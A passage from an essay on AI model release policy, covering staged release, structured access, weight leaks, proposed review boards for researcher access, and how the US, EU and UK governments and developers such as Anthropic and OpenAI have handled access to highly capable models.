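By November the arrangement had settled into two products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes a single underlying model. Fable 5.2 is open to all users, and organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. In Liang and colleagues' terms, Anthropic had moved from the inner ring of chosen partners towards the middle ring of strangers who apply and pass a check.

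### How much time a restriction buys

Nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly Anthropic went from judging all existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a public version. But the nine weeks don't measure how much time defenders gained, because Anthropic still withholds the hacking abilities in Fable 5. Defenders have until someone else offers similar abilities without the safeguards, most obviously in a model that anyone can download.

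Such a lead may last only months, judging by Anthropic's later models. Mythos 5.1, a restricted successor to Mythos 5, came out after the government had lifted its order. By November, Claude Opus 5.5, which is not a Mythos-class model, outperformed it on two cybersecurity tests when run without safeguards. Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% and 67.6%, against 78.3% and 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. An ordinary Anthropic model had caught up with a restricted one in little more than four months at most, although Mythos 5.2 was by then ahead again. The restriction that began with one model has also spread to others, and security teams now have to apply for the advanced cybersecurity abilities of Opus 5.5.

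The progress of other developers matters more to defenders, and these scores don't measure it. Anthropic lists 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on the second test, but each company's score comes from a different set of tasks. The scores also don't show when such abilities will appear in a model that anyone can download. Still, a developer that restricts a model because of its hacking abilities would be wise to plan on an advantage of months, not years. Whether that is enough time depends on how fast companies fix the flaws they find. The 10,000 flaws from Project Glasswing remain a risk until someone fixes them and users install the fixes.

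### Leaks, stripped safeguards and refused critics

A restriction can end before the developer intends it to. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* recounts that the weights leaked after twelve days. In 2023 Meta limited who could have the weights of its first Llama model, but they spread beyond that group. Such leaks become apparent when copies appear on file-sharing networks, and by then the developer can do little about them.

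Solaiman discusses the Stable Diffusion leak and calls for developers to protect against leaks during a staged release. One way is to give the weights to fewer recipients. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, with 50 recipients and about 87% with 200. The real chances are unknown, but more recipients mean more risk, and Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues noted in 2019 that every additional partner made a premature release more likely. For GPT-2, OpenAI gave some partners a secure interface to the larger versions instead of the weights, so they could collect outputs but had no weights to leak.

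Once a model has been downloaded, the usual failure is that someone removes its safeguards by further training. The developer learns of this only if altered versions appear in public. In 2023, Seger and colleagues knew of no reliable way to prevent it. They recommend that the developer's risk assessment, done before publication, cover what the model could do after fine-tuning as well as on release day. In practice, the developer's own staff should try to remove the safeguards and then repeat the tests for dangerous abilities. A model that passes only with its safeguards in place is a candidate for release through an API instead of as a download.

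Access controls can also let a developer shut out its critics. Marcus and Davis, two prominent critics of large language models, wrote in 2021 that OpenAI had refused them proper scientific access to GPT-3 for more than a year. They didn't say why, and OpenAI may have had a reason unrelated to their opinions. Much of the problem is that outsiders can't tell whether a developer is turning away critics or is just short of staff.

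Developers that grant access can also set conditions on what researchers publish. OpenAI's agreement with its GPT-2 partners required them to send it manuscripts 30 days before submitting them to a publisher, and to wait for written approval. OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds, but it also decided what counted as a safety concern. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms. This would reduce negotiation and give developers fewer chances to drop researchers whose papers they disliked.

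The neutral board proposed in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* would go further by taking the choice of early users away from the developer. In its programs for Mythos, Anthropic invites security teams and life scientists to apply but decides on the applications itself. A published application process is fairer than private invitations, and a critic whom the company turns down can point to the stated criteria but still needs someone other than Anthropic to appeal to.

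## How far the idea has shaped release policy

The clearest product of Sastry's essay is a proposal for deciding which outside researchers get access to a model. Liang and colleagues, who quote Sastry on the "design space" of release options, thought it was a problem for each developer to set its release policy alone. One developer could do serious harm by releasing an unsafe model, and developers that didn't share what they learned would each have to rediscover the same harms at their own expense. The proposal was for a foundation models review board that would work in five steps:

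1. A developer announces which models are available and which research on them it considers most critical.
2. A researcher submits a short proposal with the goals, the type of access needed and a plan for managing ethical and security risks.
3. The board, which includes the developer, reviews the proposal.
4. The board recommends approving, rejecting or deferring it, and the developer makes the final decision.
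5. If the developer approves, it gives the researcher the access.

Each decision would cover one researcher, one purpose, one model and one form of access, so it would select a single option from the range Sastry described. The board wouldn't have to agree on a general policy first. Norms would emerge from many decisions, somewhat as courts build up case law.

Step 4 is the weak point because a developer could ignore the board's advice, although the wider community would find out. Liang and colleagues expected the reviewers' discussion to change the developer's mind sometimes. They thought that a board dominated by developers would rightly struggle to win public trust, and that a board without them might achieve little. They described who should sit on the board but not who would appoint the members. A critic whose request the developer refused could at least cite the board's recommendation,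 but would still not have access to the model.

At least three other works cite the essay more briefly. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues mention it in passing. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, list it among five works on the "spectrum of model release". Bommasani and Liang co-authored three of the four citing works, and their research center published the essay. The citations show that these researchers found Sastry's formulation useful, but they are weak evidence of influence beyond a fairly small group.

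### Many options, then one line

*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford brief for policymakers, adapted Solaiman's figure of the release gradient into seven levels.

| Level of access in the brief | Example from 2023 | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Flamingo (Google DeepMind) | closed |
| Hosted | Pi (Inflection) | closed |
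| API access to the model | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | closed |
| API access to fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | closed |
| Weights available | Llama 2 (Meta) | open |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | BLOOM (BigScience) | open |
| Weights, data and code, without use restrictions | GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI) | open |

The new version is tidier than the original because it drops staged release and separates BLOOM from models without use restrictions. The brief sets out seven levels but then sorts them into two categories, because a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over their use. Bommasani and colleagues admit that this division may be too simple, since attackers can also get around the safeguards of closed models.

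They drew the line largely to protect the more open models. Some governments were considering rules that would apply to all developers but burden open ones more. For example, a law might make developers liable for whatever people generate with their models or with altered versions, but a company can't control that once it has published the weights. Bommasani and colleagues also thought that licensing only the models that take the most computing power to train would miss some of the best-documented harms. People make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent, with image models that take far less computing power to train.

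Two categories are enough for that argument, but they are less useful to a regulator concerned with closed models, because they group GPT-4, which the public could use, with Flamingo, which nobody outside Google DeepMind could use. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) likewise presented the gradient but at times reduced it, "for simplicity", to models with and without downloadable weights.

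The most direct attempt to present the full range of release options to a government came in March 2024, after the US Commerce Department asked for advice on models with widely available weights. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024) replied that weights were not always the right focus. Its 23 signatories, including Solaiman and Bommasani, asked the government to explore a "spectrum of access" that included staged release and structured access. They cited Solaiman's work but not Sastry's.

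The group saw these methods partly as a way to open up closed models. A company that wouldn't publish its weights might still let outsiders fine-tune the model in a controlled setting. For open models, the group preferred small delays and tests in proportion to the risk ("precautionary friction") to wholesale restrictions. It recommended voluntary pilot programs with little bureaucracy, and a general bias towards openness. It warned that pilots might be slow, and that someone would have to settle who pays, who is liable and how to protect privacy and intellectual property. The right participants would also depend on the risk, from a small group of authorized experts for nuclear or biological weapons to a much wider range of people for bias.

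A month earlier, Mozilla and Columbia University had brought together more than 40 researchers and practitioners to discuss what openness should mean in AI. The resulting paper, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), replaced the single scale with separate choices. Under "type of release" it lists whether access widens in stages, whether users must register or qualify, and whether the developer also runs the model for people who could download it. A developer can combine all three, so separate choices describe real releases better than a single scale does.

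Basdevant and colleagues also sorted earlier work by whether it treats openness as a gradient, a score or a binary. They put both the Stanford brief and the paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues under "gradient", although both divide models into two groups by whether the weights are public. The mix-up is understandable, since both works first describe many options.

### What governments did with the range

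In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for a report on models with widely available weights, so the order had already separated those models from the rest. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, wrote the report. Its *Background* chapter does describe a "spectrum of model openness", though, and covers structured access and staged release, citing Shevlane and Solaiman.

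NTIA's *Policy Approaches* chapter considers whether the government should restrict public weights, monitor the risks, or accept and even promote openness. It lists structured access and compulsory staged release as forms of restriction. Structured access would determine who could run a model, fine-tune it or build it into other software. A government agency might also have to approve a model's license before the developer published the weights.

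The Working Group presented structured access as a way to open closed models, and NTIA presented it as a way to restrict open ones. Both can be right, because structured access gives a model more users if the developer would otherwise have kept it private, and fewer if the developer would otherwise have published the weights. Anyone who proposes a middle option should therefore say whether it would replace keeping the model private or publishing the weights.

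NTIA's notes give a rough idea of where it found these options. Its discussion of restrictions cites a comment from RAND, a research institute, on structured access and one from Anthony Barrett on staged release. The same chapter cites the Working Group, but on the benefits of openness and the secure storage of research. These citations don't show that the group influenced NTIA's thinking on access, though it may have.

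In July 2024, NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor risks but not restrict the weights of currently available systems. It used a strict version of marginal risk, which counted only the risk that future open models would add beyond that of closed models, older technologies and the open models already published. This invites the problem of the moving baseline, because each open model published becomes part of the baseline for the next. NTIA partly recognized this danger, writing that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to publish another equally unsafe one.

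It also noted that most research on what these models can do uses models that developers have already released. Evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might therefore appear only after release. This is a good argument for staged release, which can produce some of that evidence while a developer can still change its plans.

By 2026 the US government was intervening in individual releases. It ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told employees that the company would comply by starting with a small group of business customers, according to a Verge article quoted in the blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*. This was a graduated release prompted by a government request. In July, TechCrunch examined how little the public knows about the way the government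 evaluates and approves such models, according to a notice from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (*How did the government decide OpenAI’s frontier model was safe to release?*, 2026). Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials compared several release options or just wanted a delay.

The European Union's AI Act bases a model's obligations partly on its openness and partly on the computing power used to train it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues describe open models as partly exempt from the obligations. When negotiators agreed on the law in December 2023, Bommasani and colleagues understood the exemption to cover open models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. Basdevant and colleagues give the same figure as the threshold at which the law treats a model as one of the most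 advanced, which regulators watch more closely. Neither criterion distinguishes an API for vetted researchers from one for the general public.

Computing power is easy to quantify but an imperfect measure of danger. The Working Group made this point about a similar US threshold of 10²⁶ operations, noting that the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 used far less computing power than many language models but still carried risks.

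The United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute used language closer to Sastry's. Its early priorities included open-source systems and "those deployed with various forms of access controls". But the institute was deciding what to study, so it could look at the whole range of release options. Legislators have to specify which developers a law covers, which pushes them towards drawing a line even if they accept that release is a matter of degree.

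### What developers disclose

Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies for the 2025 index and assessed 13 of them on 100 transparency indicators. Seven disclosed the stages in which they release their main model. Google, for instance, said it starts with internal tests, then moves to trusted outside testers and a small share of users, and sometimes adds countries and languages in phases. It requires further testing before people under 18 can use a product.

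This is evidence that companies commonly release models in stages, or at least say they do. The other six companies may also do so without saying it, and a company can earn the point without showing that it kept to its plan. The forum post *Staged release* notes that the term has also grown vaguer since GPT-2. A company can now use it for an ordinary product launch that reaches one country before another.

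Only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they give some outsiders special access and roughly how many people in universities, industry, nonprofits and governments receive it. For the other 11 companies, readers of the index can't tell how many people have special access.

Wan and colleagues cite Sastry on the range of release options, but their overview labels five of the 13 models "open weights" and the other eight "API". These labels are a poor guide to how much else a company reveals. Among the companies that publish weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points out of 100 for transparency, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, below the overall average of about 41.

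None of this shows that the essay influenced the developers' behavior. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues had described GPT-2's staged release more than two years before Sastry wrote, and the GPT-3 API was also older than the essay. Sastry had worked on GPT-3, so OpenAI's practice more likely influenced the essay than the reverse. Companies have also had their own commercial and safety reasons to limit access.

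### Who controls access

Companies are increasingly restricting their most capable models, and TIME asked in April 2026 who should govern access to them (CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026)). At present, the companies mostly govern it themselves. Every control that lets a developer stop a criminal also lets the developer decide what everyone else may do, a difficulty that *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* describes as a "tension between concentrating power and mitigating risks".

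Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues compare closed developers to social media platforms because both set the limits of acceptable speech for very large numbers of people. Someone who has a model's weights can set different limits. Researchers also depend on the company's choices. Companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat experiments on them, and safety filters can block legitimate work. One research team simulating human behavior, including toxic speech, needed a model without filters. Bommasani and colleagues add that a closed developer can gain power over the markets that depend on its model by selling its own products in them.

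Defenders of graduated access can reply that public weights spread power less than they seem to. The Working Group points out that computing power, data and expertise would remain concentrated, and Solaiman and colleagues note that a fully open system may still be out of reach for many of the people it affects. This is true of individuals, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a single university or company with enough processors can alter an open model and offer its version to everyone else. People can therefore benefit from having several sets of rules even if they can't run the model themselves.

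A better reply to the objection is to keep access limited but give more people a say in who gets it. Seger and colleagues, who call the choice between fully open and fully closed "a false dichotomy", suggest democratic processes that give more people influence over how developers build and release models. Liang and colleagues similarly argue that democracy means making decisions collectively and by fair procedures, which is different from giving everyone the model. This answers the objection in principle, but the review board Liang and colleagues propose would leave the decision with the developer.

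The US government's 2026 order on Fable 5 showed that someone outside a company can overrule it. But the order took access away, and the power to do that doesn't help a researcher whom Anthropic turns down. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* also raises the concern that a government able to hold back models will use that power to influence how they describe the world. Moving the decision from a company to officials who don't explain themselves replaces one gatekeeper with another. To answer the objection, an outside body would need the power to widen access as well as narrow it, and would have to publish its reasons.
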